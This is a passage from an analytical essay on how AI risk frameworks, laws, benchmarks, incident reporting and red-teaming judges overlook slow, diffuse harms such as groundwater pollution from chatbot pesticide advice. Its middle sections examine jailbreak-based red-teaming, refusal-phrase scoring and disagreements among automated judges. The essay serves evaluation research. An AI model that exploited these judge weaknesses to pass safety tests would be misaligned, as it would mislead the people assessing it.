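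New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced New York's definition of the harms with California's and specified a single incident. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats the three routes and the exception for public information almost word for word. Both states wanted a shared definition that companies could apply, and neither appears to have had slow harm in mind.

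### The environment in the European code

The European Union's list is more open. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code must list the risks that could stem from their model and then decide which are "systemic".

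Appendix 1 gives companies five types of risk to start from: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also includes examples that companies "will draw upon", among them risks to the environment and non-human welfare. The appendix lists the ecological environment again under sources of risk, where companies should consider the vulnerability of the surroundings a model might affect. A district with shallow groundwater and thousands of private wells would seem to count as vulnerable.

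The appendix then lists features that help make a risk systemic, though a risk need not have all of them. One is high velocity, meaning that the harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond. Others are that the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, and that it grows with the number of people the model reaches. Pollution of an aquifer, for example, would be slow but could be permanent and affect many people. Slow harms qualify more easily here than under OpenAI's criteria, which require them to be irremediable.

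But the appendix also names three essential characteristics. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, the impact must be able to spread at scale, and the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities". The experts who chaired the drafting explain that the last phrase means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Even an old, mediocre model can wrongly tell a farmer to rinse a spray tank by the well, so pollution from bad advice seems to lack the third characteristic, for much the same reason that it fails OpenAI's "net new" criterion.

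A company may read the code more broadly than that, since it also calls for signatories to apply the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete. But the company must include four risks that the code specifies in advance: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework lists exactly these four, so for this company at least, the invitation to consider the environment has added nothing to the published list.

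OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own framework, but manipulation, a closely related risk, now appears in the document it wrote for regulators. A regulator can therefore get a diffuse harm onto a company's list, but that does not ensure the company will measure it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

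### Twelve hazards for everyday use

A general safety benchmark is a more natural place than a catastrophe framework to cover mediocre advice about aphids. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 of a benchmark intended as an industry standard. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and universities, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. It has twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: suicide and self-harm, violent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are nonphysical: hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, and nonviolent crimes such as fraud. The remaining two, sexual content and specialized advice, count as hazards only in some contexts.

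Specialized advice is the obvious category for the farmer's question, but it covers only elections, finance, health and law, so it might include a question about whether well water is safe to drink but not one about how often to spray beans. Even on those four subjects, the benchmark accepts advice that carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. An answer can also fail by calling a dangerous activity categorically safe. That rule might catch a model that described an insecticide as harmless, but the benchmark has no prompt written to elicit such an answer.

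The prompts make that unlikely because they are written to sound like malicious or vulnerable users, some naive and some with a basic idea of how to get around a model's safeguards. The farmer with aphids is not malicious, or vulnerable in the benchmark's sense.

A working group open to anyone, though mostly made up of researchers and engineers, chose the hazards by consensus. It wanted a simple taxonomy that governments and companies would widely accept. These aims are sensible, but they presumably favour harms that everyone in the group already recognises. People from very different places can agree that a chatbot should not help build a nerve agent, but they would need an agronomist and a local soil map to agree on how much nitrogen is too much.

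Ghosh and colleagues do state some of what AILuminate leaves out, including the "cumulative effects of repeated interactions". Gaikwad recommends that every benchmark declare its exclusions, since otherwise nobody can judge whether they matter. But AILuminate's phrase appears in a passage about longer conversations and most naturally refers to one person talking to a model many times, so it probably doesn't cover the farmers at the well, who may each ask only once.

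### How incidents add to the list

A missing harm can get onto a list after it has hurt somebody. The European code requires companies to consider serious incidents and near misses when they compile their list of risks. Researchers collect failures in public databases, which developers use to write new tests. This is probably the main way lists improve, so it matters which harms count as incidents.

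Formal definitions of AI incidents can cover slow harms. The definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes a series of events that leads only indirectly to harm, and it lists harm to the environment. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes serious harm to property or the environment. A polluted well could arguably meet either definition.

In practice, somebody has to notice a harm before it gets onto the list. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting rules would catch the cases they are meant to catch. They drew eight criteria from AI laws and from older systems in public health, finance and nuclear safety, then applied them to ten incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but poorly for harms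 that were individually small.

The researchers attribute the problem to four patterns in how officials design reporting rules, all of which apply to the well. Most rules require proof that harm has already happened, which for groundwater may take decades. They assess incidents individually, so a thousand trivial incidents still count as trivial. Some of their thresholds, such as "serious harm to a person's health", are impossible for a developer to check, while others are precise but too high for moderate harms to reach. And they are written for discrete events, although some harms are "standing conditions" with no clear beginning or end.

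Gomez and colleagues' main example of a standing condition is psychological. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed signs that might indicate psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation need look like an emergency. The researchers found that their criteria could catch this case only because one criterion groups incidents with a common cause. The EU's rules for digital failures in finance already require banks to group incidents this way. The result is less certain than it first appears, because the researchers classify the case as one that would trigger escalation but also report that it did not reach the required severity in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions.

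For standing conditions, they propose monitoring against a tolerance, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses rise well above the usual level. This would suit a model whose advice suddenly got worse after an update. It would help much less with a model that had recommended too much nitrogen from the start, because the excess would already be part of the baseline. Nitrate is also harder for the developer to monitor than signs of distress, because it appears in other people's water and not in the conversation. None of the ten incidents concerned farming or pollution, so applying these four patterns to the well is an inference, though an easy one.

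Reporting deadlines are less of an obstacle to reporting slow harms than the requirement to date the incident. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, and both require them to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These periods start when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe one has occurred, so a developer could meet the deadline even for a harm that takes thirty years to appear. But both states also require the report to include the date of the incident, which may be hard to give for a harm that develops gradually.

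The two laws also have different review processes. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and companies it covers, which leaves out the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office will publish an annual report starting in 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the law.

#### A field of sesame

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in the Chinese city of Chuzhou, asked a chatbot how to protect ten hectares of sesame from weeds and insects. The chatbot gave him a complete plan for spraying the field from the air with two herbicides and two insecticides. Soybean growers use one of the herbicides, fomesafen, against broadleaf weeds. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant, and the day after the spraying Wu's seedlings were dying along with the weeds.

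The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the details in *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). Wu had used the chatbot for over a year. He doubted it at first, but its answers about fertiliser and pesticides had been good, and in time he just did as it said. He had never noticed the small print at the top of the chat warning that the AI might be wrong. When he asked it afterwards what had happened, the chatbot correctly identified the fomesafen as the cause. Within weeks, TechRadar had also reported the story in *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*.

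Suppose the plan had left out the fomesafen and kept everything else. The sesame would have lived and Wu would have been pleased. One of the two insecticides was thiamethoxam, a neonicotinoid, a class that Wyckhuys criticised for its effect on bees. Rain might have carried some of it into a ditch or down towards the groundwater, but no reporter would have come to Chuzhou to ask about that. Some of the spray may well have left the real field in the same way, but the published accounts are about the seedlings.

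The company's customer service said it would look for the web page behind the chatbot's bad advice and record Wu's loss. If developers learn from the case, they will probably test whether their models recommend herbicides that kill the crop, and they should. But pesticide advice would then be on the list as an acute harm, and a model could pass the new test by recommending products that pollute the stream without harming the sesame.

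For a related reason, Gaikwad doubts that incident reports can close the coverage gap. Databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they under-record harm to people whom such news rarely covers. Wu's story was covered anyway, perhaps because ten hectares of dead seedlings make a striking photograph. Harm from slightly contaminated water is even harder to record, because the people who drink it may not know they have been harmed and so can't report it in any language.

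### The case for a short list

There are good reasons to keep a list short. OpenAI says its high bar gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Work on fertiliser would also take engineers' time away from bioweapons. This reasoning mostly holds for a framework about catastrophes, but it justifies ranking risks by size, and arsenic in drinking water has killed enough people to belong in such a framework. It also doesn't explain why a general benchmark that covers defamation leaves out farm chemicals. AILuminate has 2,000 prompts for each hazard across its practice and official sets, so a thirteenth category would make it about a twelfth larger. Finding people who can judge the answers would probably cost more than writing the questions.

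Definitions built around single incidents also appeal because their thresholds are clear. A developer can tell whether fifty people have died in an explosion, and Gomez and colleagues are right that vaguer rules are hard to follow. But slow harms can have clear thresholds too. Europe limits pesticides in drinking water, and routine testing against that limit finally exposed the chlordecone pollution. The financial rules that group related failures also use plain numbers, such as 100,000 affected clients. The hard part is connecting a model's answer to the pesticide level in a well, and a single-incident definition gives nobody a reason to try.

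Wu's case is a fair test of the most tempting defence, which is that other regulators already deal with chemicals. A local pesticide dealer could have told him that fomesafen is for soybeans. According to 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), another Chinese report, Anhui province runs a telephone hotline where specialists answer questions about pesticides and fertiliser, and local technicians will visit a farm to look at the crop. Wu asked the chatbot instead, and he had stopped checking its answers because it was usually right. One farmer can't show how common this is, but other farmers will have the same reason to stop checking.

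Regulators make the developer's job easier, because a tester can often check whether a model's advice is legal by reading the product label, without expertise in toxicology. This check is less reassuring for slow harms, because the approved instructions may be wrong, as they were for chlordecone. A hotline would not have helped the banana growers either, since farmers tend to call when a crop is dying and their bananas were healthy.

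## How prompts and judges turn answers into a failure rate

If a developer did put farm chemicals on its list, testers would turn the farmer's question about aphids into a test item. They would send it to the model, a judge would mark the answer, and the mark would count toward a failure rate. An answer that recommends rinsing the tank by the yard tap would probably still pass, because each step leaves out some of the harm.

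### Prompts from people who mean harm

Most red-teaming prompts are requests that a model should refuse. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers most often reused AdvBench, a set of 520 requests for things like bomb instructions, hacking help and fake news. With requests like these, a tester can count compliance as failure and refusal as safety. This doesn't work for the farmer's question about aphids, because good and bad advice both comply with the request, and a refusal doesn't help the farmer.

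Fourteen of the 76 papers use a particularly crude version of the shortcut, in which an attack counts as successful if the answer contains no phrase typical of a refusal. Wan and colleagues tried a list of 37 such phrases, including "I'm sorry", "never" and "is not". With that list, an answer that told the farmer never to rinse a tank near a well would count as a refusal, and equally sound advice containing none of the phrases would count as a successful attack.

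Interviews by the same two lead researchers help explain why testers choose such prompts. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts for the ones that break the model. Such a search rewards variety, but testers can do it without asking who would type a prompt or who would be harmed by the answer, and the interviewees often left the question of "risk for whom" open. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic research than about company red teams.

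*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a place for the farmer in its scheme, which separates deliberate misuse from cases in which users are harmed and cases in which they unintentionally harm others. Its example of the last is an employer who trusts a model's biased judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. To test for that, or for the tank advice, evaluators have to write ordinary questions from people with no bad intentions.

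One of the 22 interviewees had seen such a question, about whether long phone use damages the eyes. The model's answer in English was a harsh warning that it would ruin the user's vision, while its answer in Chinese dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. The interviewee gave this as an example of answers varying between languages, but it is also everyday advice about a harm that would take years to appear.

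### One answer at a time

Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only with single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such tests miss harms that develop over a long relationship between a person and a model. They imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but the student gradually comes to depend on it. Similarly, hundreds of slightly biased answers could change whom a recruiter hires, even though one alone may make little difference.

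They therefore call for tests that run over time and measure changes in people, such as their beliefs, decisions and dependence on the model. Testers could run experiments with volunteers, study records of real conversations, or have software play the user where an experiment might hurt someone. Existing safety tests that involve several turns of conversation often still assume a malicious user, so a longer conversation alone would not be enough.

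This is a good argument, and tests of this sort would catch a lot that single exchanges miss. A researcher can follow one student for a year as the student's dependence builds up. But these tests would not do much to detect the pesticide in the well, because it builds up in groundwater from many farmers' tanks, and even a hundred turns of conversation with one farmer would cover only one farm. The neighbours who drink the water may never have used a chatbot.

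Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend testing for "compositional risk", in which individually harmless actions become harmful in combination. The definition fits the case of the well, although they mainly have in mind successive turns of a conversation, and a tester would here have to combine similar answers to different people. Developers have the records to count such answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that outside researchers rarely get access to those records because of privacy and commercial secrecy. They also describe a study that paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of the users' emotional well-being. A survey of users would find the lonely student but would not reach the farmer's neighbours.

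### What the judge reads

The judge then decides whether the answer is harmful, usually by a standard that someone else set. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 (86.8%) report an attack success rate. Only five develop their own definition of harm, and 23 give none. Another 23 borrow a definition from earlier work, and 18 leave the definition to the judge model, with some papers combining approaches. Fifty-three reuse an existing list of risks, so if the original list left out farm chemicals, the later papers will tend to leave them out too.

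To find out how much the choice of judge matters, the researchers gave identical answers to eight automated judges. They used all 520 AdvBench requests and two small, older models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One attack added a computer-generated string of characters to each request, and the other altered the model itself to suppress refusals. This produced 2,080 answers. The first author also labelled the 1,040 answers from the first attack by hand, and counted 48 as successful. The results for that attack were:

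| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
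| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of them failed attacks. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable than Llama 3 under HarmBench but less vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation, while the human labels showed little difference. Some disagreements were errors, such as when OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. In other cases the judges applied different standards. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two classifiers flagged as violent and two other judges treated as parody.

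Wan and colleagues explain many of these disagreements by distinguishing instruction compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) from harmful consequence (whether the output could cause harm). Their own labelling rule mixes the two. For weapons and hacking, an answer counts as a success if it gives steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count.

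Whether a model complied doesn't show whether its answer to the farmer's question is harmful, so a judge would have to consider the consequences, which takes knowledge that most judges lack. The researcher who labelled the answers could tell whether code would run, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was true. A judge who knows nothing about groundwater may likewise think the yard tap is a sensible place to rinse a tank. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computing, although one said that judging instructions for poison gas requires professionals.

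An agronomist would do better, but would still see only the text, which doesn't show how deep the groundwater is or who drinks it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. Reports also rarely cover what people could have done without the model. The paper is concerned with malicious users, but both gaps also matter for the farmer, who may not follow the advice, or may already have been rinsing the tank by the tap for years without the model's advice.

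The experiment by Wan and colleagues was small, with one person's labels, one set of English prompts and two old models. Their review also covers only major-conference papers presented as red-teaming, so company practice may differ. But all eight judges marked the same answers, so their disagreement doesn't depend on whose labels are right. There is little reason to expect more agreement on answers about spray tanks than on those about fake news and bombs.

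### The pass mark

Even a judge who knew every consequence would miss slow harm by marking each answer as a pass or a fail. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the judge can measure the harm from each answer exactly, in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The judge fails any answer that causes a loss of at least 0.01 DALY, or about three and a half days.

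A million answers about rinsing tanks each cause a loss of 0.0001 DALY, which is about 53 minutes of healthy life, shared among the neighbours. Ten answers about mixing concentrate in a closed shed each cause a loss of 1 DALY, or 10 DALYs in total. Those ten answers all fail, while the million answers about rinsing tanks all pass, even though they cause a total loss of 100 DALYs.

If the test covered all of these answers, the failure rate would be about 0.001%. The developer could bring it down to zero by correcting the ten answers about the shed, which would remove only 9% of the harm. In general, the total harm from answers that pass can approach

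number of answers × pass mark

With a mark of 0.01 DALY, a million passing answers could together cause up to 10,000 DALYs of harm. The mark limits the harm from any one answer, but the permitted total grows as more people use the model. A stricter mark is impractical. It would have to fall to 0.0001 DALY to catch the tank advice, and the judge might then have to fail directions that send someone on a slightly longer drive.

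The failure rate also gives every prompt the same weight. In a test of 500 prompts, a question that a million farmers ask counts the same as one that nobody has ever asked. All this matters only if small losses to many people add up to something serious, which is both a moral and an arithmetical question. But counting each small loss as zero, as a pass mark does, assumes without discussion that they don't.

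The cutoffs used in real tests are also somewhat arbitrary. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers for harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above as successes, but the same ratings gave 1.3% when they counted only 5s, as some researchers do.

Some researchers keep the grades instead, which recovers information. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reports a test of AI agents in which a defence cut the attack success rate to zero, but a severity scale still picked up one seriously harmful episode. But a graded scale can still miss slow harm. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts answers into four levels by severity and likelihood. Harm is "negligible" if the worst case is mild or extremely unlikely. The tank advice would probably count as negligible, because each neighbour faces either a tiny loss or a tiny risk, and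 the definitions of the levels don't mention how many people are exposed.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses another scale, which rates from 1 to 7 how likely advice is to harm a particular user, given that user's circumstances. A judge who knew that the farmer had a shallow well could rate the tank advice as riskier for the farmer, but the rating would still leave out harm to the neighbours.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

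A better scale could ask the judge to take into account how many people are affected. But people often give much the same answer whether a problem is small or enormous, which psychologists call scope insensitivity.

The best-known evidence comes from a study that Exxon paid for after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. The company expected the government to claim damages based on surveys of how much people would pay to protect nature, and the researchers tested whether such surveys work. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. They read about migrating waterfowl dying in ponds of waste oil and were asked for the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets. Some people read that the nets would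 save about 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000.

The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The researchers concluded that such surveys were too unreliable for setting damages. The result suited Exxon, but it is hard to see how the company's interest could have produced such similar averages from a simple questionnaire.

The study's design is open to criticism. The questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the birds on that migration route, so anyone who thought in percentages saw a much smaller difference. Answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, which meant that the averages for the smallest and largest numbers of birds had to differ by almost $30 to stand out from chance. The study therefore can't rule out a modest increase, but it does rule out anything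 close to a proportional one, which would have taken the average from $80 to $8,000. Even so, households can't pay more than their budgets allow, a limit that doesn't apply to a judge rating how harmful an answer is.

Kevin Boyle, one of the original researchers, raised another problem in a foreword to the 2010 edition. Each person saw only one number of birds, whereas shoppers can compare products. Boyle cites later research in which people compared several options and responded more to the size of the problem. This makes people look more sensible, but it is bad for red-teaming, because a judge who sees one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with, just like the people in the malls.

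Language models may have a similar weakness. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how nine models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums of money. The ratings grew roughly in line with the sum raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. At the top of that range, a sum ten times as large gets a rating about 2.3 times as strong, and at the bottom only about 2% stronger. The models were rating feelings about money rather than estimating harm, and it is reasonable for the tenth pound to matter less than the first. Still, a tester who asks a model "how harmful is this?" should check whether the answer changes with the number of victims. It may be safer to ask for the number of victims and the loss to each, then multiply the two in a separate step.

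### What red-teaming is for

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it is meant to find failures, not to measure total harm, and finding failures is what it does well. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, says that it works best when everyone can agree that a tester has found a flaw. At the 2023 DEF CON event, one of the 21 fixed challenges was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and more than a thousand attempts succeeded. A developer can fix a leak like that without estimating how much damage it would do. The paper finds red-teaming less useful where the outcome is more complicated than a yes or a no.

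The reply is a better defense of searching for failures than of the failure rate. Readers will naturally take a lower published rate to mean a safer model. Friedler and colleagues warn against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval, and recommend combining it with other checks, including impact assessments and outside audits. A developer that follows this advice can reasonably leave estimating total harm to the other checks, as long as at least one of them does so.

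The reply also doesn't explain why red teams should miss the tank advice. Telling a farmer to rinse a spray tank beside a well is a specific flaw, and a tester who knew about groundwater could report it after reading one answer. The developer could correct it without calculating a DALY. The developer needs that calculation when it has a long list of flaws and must choose which to fix first, because the answer about the shed will always look worse to someone who doesn't know how many farmers are asking about the tank.

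## What tests of AI advice on farming and the environment have found

Researchers have begun to test models on pollution, farm chemicals and wildlife, and the results look contradictory. Most models gave almost no harmful answers in one test, but in another, every model included environmentally harmful behaviour in about half to two-thirds of its answers. Three models took both tests, so better models in the first test can't explain the gap.

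### Near zero, or more than half

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on a large safety benchmark that covers seven kinds of environmental risk. One is direct pollution, which includes dumped wastewater, chemical leaks and "excessive agrochemical use". Another is overexploitation of resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater. The rest are misconduct in recycling, encroachment on habitats, harm to biodiversity, bad environmental decisions by planners, and AI's own energy and water use. GPT-4o judged the answers against written criteria for each risk.

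When the researchers sent the prompts as written, 19 of the 22 models failed on fewer than 5% of them, including six that had no failures. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, failed on 11.43%. On direct pollution, 18 models had no failures. Most models did worse when the researchers added jailbreaks, which are scripts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

The samples behind these numbers are small. Every model's failure rate for a single risk is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 prompts per risk and 140 in all. A model that fails one pollution question in ten on average has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing all 20.

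A larger doubt is whether the models gave safe advice or only refused plainly harmful requests. Tong and colleagues themselves take the low rates to mean that models can suppress "explicit environmentally harmful behaviors", but the farmer with aphids isn't asking for anything explicitly harmful.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Large Language Models*, built a test of how language models answer people like the farmer. They searched 36 Chinese environmental laws for banned or restricted behaviours that ordinary people might commit without meaning harm, such as burning waste in the open or disturbing wildlife, and picked 70. A GPT model then wrote questions as if from people whose legitimate plans could easily lead to one of these behaviours. After human review, 1,068 questions remained, none of which mentions environmental harm. In one, the user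 wants help promoting a fireworks show on a beach.

The researchers sent the questions to five models. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer adopted the harmful behaviour and whether it warned the user. In full-length English answers, the models adopted the behaviour between 48% of the time (GPT-5) and 68% (Qwen3-Max). Between 5% and 24% of all answers adopted it without any environmental or legal warning. The three models that took both tests scored as follows:

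| Model | Failure rate in Tong and colleagues' test | Adopted the harmful behaviour in Luo and colleagues' test | Adopted it with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 62% | 17% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.7% | 64% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 61% | 17% |

The two tests used different questions, judges and definitions of failure, so the table alone doesn't prove that the phrasing of the request caused the difference in results. But Luo and colleagues also made a comparison within their own test by having the user openly ask about the harmful behaviour. The five models then warned of the right kind of damage in 83% to 90% of full-length answers, so they can evidently recognise the harm when the user names it. Near-zero failure rates are therefore decent evidence that a model will object to an openly harmful request, but they are weak evidence about its everyday advice.

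The adoption rates don't measure how often the harmful behaviour comes up in ordinary use, because the questions were written to draw it out. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the models tested, and it came first. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of 200 judgements, so the general level of the results is fairly credible, but GPT-5's lead deserves some suspicion.

### How much a warning helps

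Luo and colleagues count an answer as a success if it offers a safe alternative, or if it adopts the harmful behaviour but names the damage it could do. GPT-5 succeeds 85% of the time, but 35% of its answers succeed by attaching an accurate warning to a harmful plan. For example, an answer would pass if it told a farmer to rinse a pesticide tank by the yard tap and added that pesticide can reach groundwater.

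Such a warning protects the well only if the farmer acts on it, and the study didn't measure whether farmers do. Wu, the sesame farmer, never noticed his chatbot's general disclaimer. A specific warning inside the answer is harder to overlook, but the farmer still has to work out where else to rinse the tank.

Many warnings also disappear when the user wants a short reply, as someone typing on a phone in a field often will. When the researchers repeated the English questions with a request for a short response, the share of answers that adopted the harmful behaviour without a warning rose from 5% to 15% for GPT-5, and from 17–24% to 43–48% for the other four models.

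The researchers partly remedied this problem by simply adding a standing instruction to consider environmental and legal consequences and to remind users of specific risks. Silent adoption then fell to between 0% and 13% of short answers. The models still adopted the harmful behaviour in 43% to 56% of short answers, down from 57% to 72%, so the instruction did more to add warnings than to change the plans.

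A smaller set of questions about protected species suggests which requests prompt a warning. The models intervened most often when users asked about buying or hunting a protected animal, or about buying, selling or shipping a protected plant. They intervened least over routine care, such as feeding, watering and fertilising. Advice on watering a rare plant may not need a conservation warning, so some of these low scores may be harmless. But the pattern is discouraging for catching slow diffuse harm, because farmers' questions about spraying and fertiliser also sound like routine care.

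### Greener than the average German

Another way to test a model is to ask for its opinions. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) gave 31 models 17 statements from a long-running German survey of environmental awareness. Seven concern feelings, such as worry about the conditions we leave to future generations, and ten concern beliefs, such as how resources should be used. The paper compared the models' answers with those of 2,552 people surveyed in 2024. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both feelings and beliefs, and only four scored below it on both.

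These opinions are weak evidence about the advice models give, partly because they shifted when the researchers assigned the models a role, such as chief financial officer, and when the user claimed to hold that role. People who ask for farming advice usually reveal something about themselves, and a model that adapts its views to a chief financial officer may also adapt them to a grower worried about this year's crop.

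The models' opinions also only loosely match the value they put on damage. A model can express more concern than the average German and still price the harm below the German Environment Agency's estimate. When Kunkel and colleagues asked the models to price a tonne of carbon dioxide, most answers fell between €50 and €200, well below the agency's estimate of €300 in climate damage.

Even if a model's stated concern for the environment were stable and sounded sincere, its advice could still fail to reflect that concern. The models in the study by Luo and colleagues could describe environmental damage accurately when someone raised it, but often planned the damaging activity when nobody did. A survey raises the subject in every question, so it doesn't test what a model would tell the farmer with aphids, who never mentions the environment.

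### Advice on doing without pesticides

A model could prevent some slow harm by telling farmers how to control pests without chemicals. In mid-2025, Wyckhuys tested the free versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek by asking how well methods such as predatory insects, microbes and plant extracts work against nine major insect pests, weeds and plant diseases.

Both chatbots invented control agents or scientific references. Their estimates of how well the methods work in the field also differed so much that ChatGPT's average figures accounted for less than 3% of the variation in DeepSeek's, and a method that one rated highly might get a low rating from the other. Some of the information they gave about their sources also made no sense. For the silverleaf whitefly, the number of publications ChatGPT gave as its sources was higher for China than for the whole world.

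Wyckhuys still found that both models got the broad trends right, and concluded that such models could support decisions on farms under rigorous human oversight. That conclusion is fair for a scientist or an agronomist who can check the references, but less reassuring for a farmer who turned to the chatbot because no agronomist was available. Both models are also old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

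Every prompt was a detailed request for non-chemical methods, so the test can't show whether either chatbot would mention ladybirds to someone who simply asked how to get rid of aphids, which is the question that matters most for the well.

### Checking the dose against the manual

Most tests of farming advice compare the model's answer with an official one. The largest described here, *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026), comes from Bangladesh. It has 85,979 questions and answers in Bengali, drawn from 284 government and institutional publications. Some cover general knowledge, treatments or tables, and others are questions that a model shouldn't answer straight away. An answer about treatment counts as correct only if it matches the chemical, dose and unit in the publication.

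The researchers put 346 treatment questions to five ready-made models and a small one that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the benchmark's own material. The best model answered 44% correctly without help, and the best score rose only to 54% when the researchers supplied the relevant passage. Some of the failures are technicalities, since a model that gives the active ingredient instead of the product name is marked wrong.

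Hallucinations, which here means recommendations that the source doesn't support, are more worrying. In one example, the manual recommends spraying rice blast, a fungal disease, with 2 grams of mancozeb per litre of water, but a model recommends 5 grams per litre of a different fungicide. Even when given the right passage, the six models made such errors in 4.05% to 7.00% of answers.

The passage made hallucinations more common in two of the models, raising LLaMA-3.1-8B's rate from 1.73% to 5.49% and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.02% to 4.62%. Without the passage, these models had rarely recommended anything specific, so few of their recommendations could be wrong. A low error rate on its own may therefore only mean that a model avoids specific recommendations. The passage still helped both models overall, because their correct answers rose far more than their errors did.

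The benchmark may also overstate how well a model performs, because software wrote most of the questions. The researchers separately collected 1,000 questions from farmers, including 300 from interviews, and tested the models on 350 of the 1,000. The fine-tuned model ranked first on the benchmark's general questions, scoring 0.314 for how closely its wording matched the reference answers, but third on the farmers' questions, scoring 0.117.

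#### Questions to ask before answering

The Bengali benchmark includes many questions that a model shouldn't answer yet. One is "My rice has a pest, tell me which pesticide to give", because nobody has identified the pest. In some cases the model should decline or refer the farmer to a local adviser, and in others it should ask for a missing detail, such as which crop has yellow leaves.

All the models did badly on a sample of 323 such questions. The ready-made models did the right thing between 2.79% and 23.79% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so once (0.31%). Reza and colleagues suggest that training on examples that always contain an answer taught the fine-tuned model to always answer, but they didn't test this. They compared it only with other models, not with its own earlier version, so some of the gap may have existed before the training.

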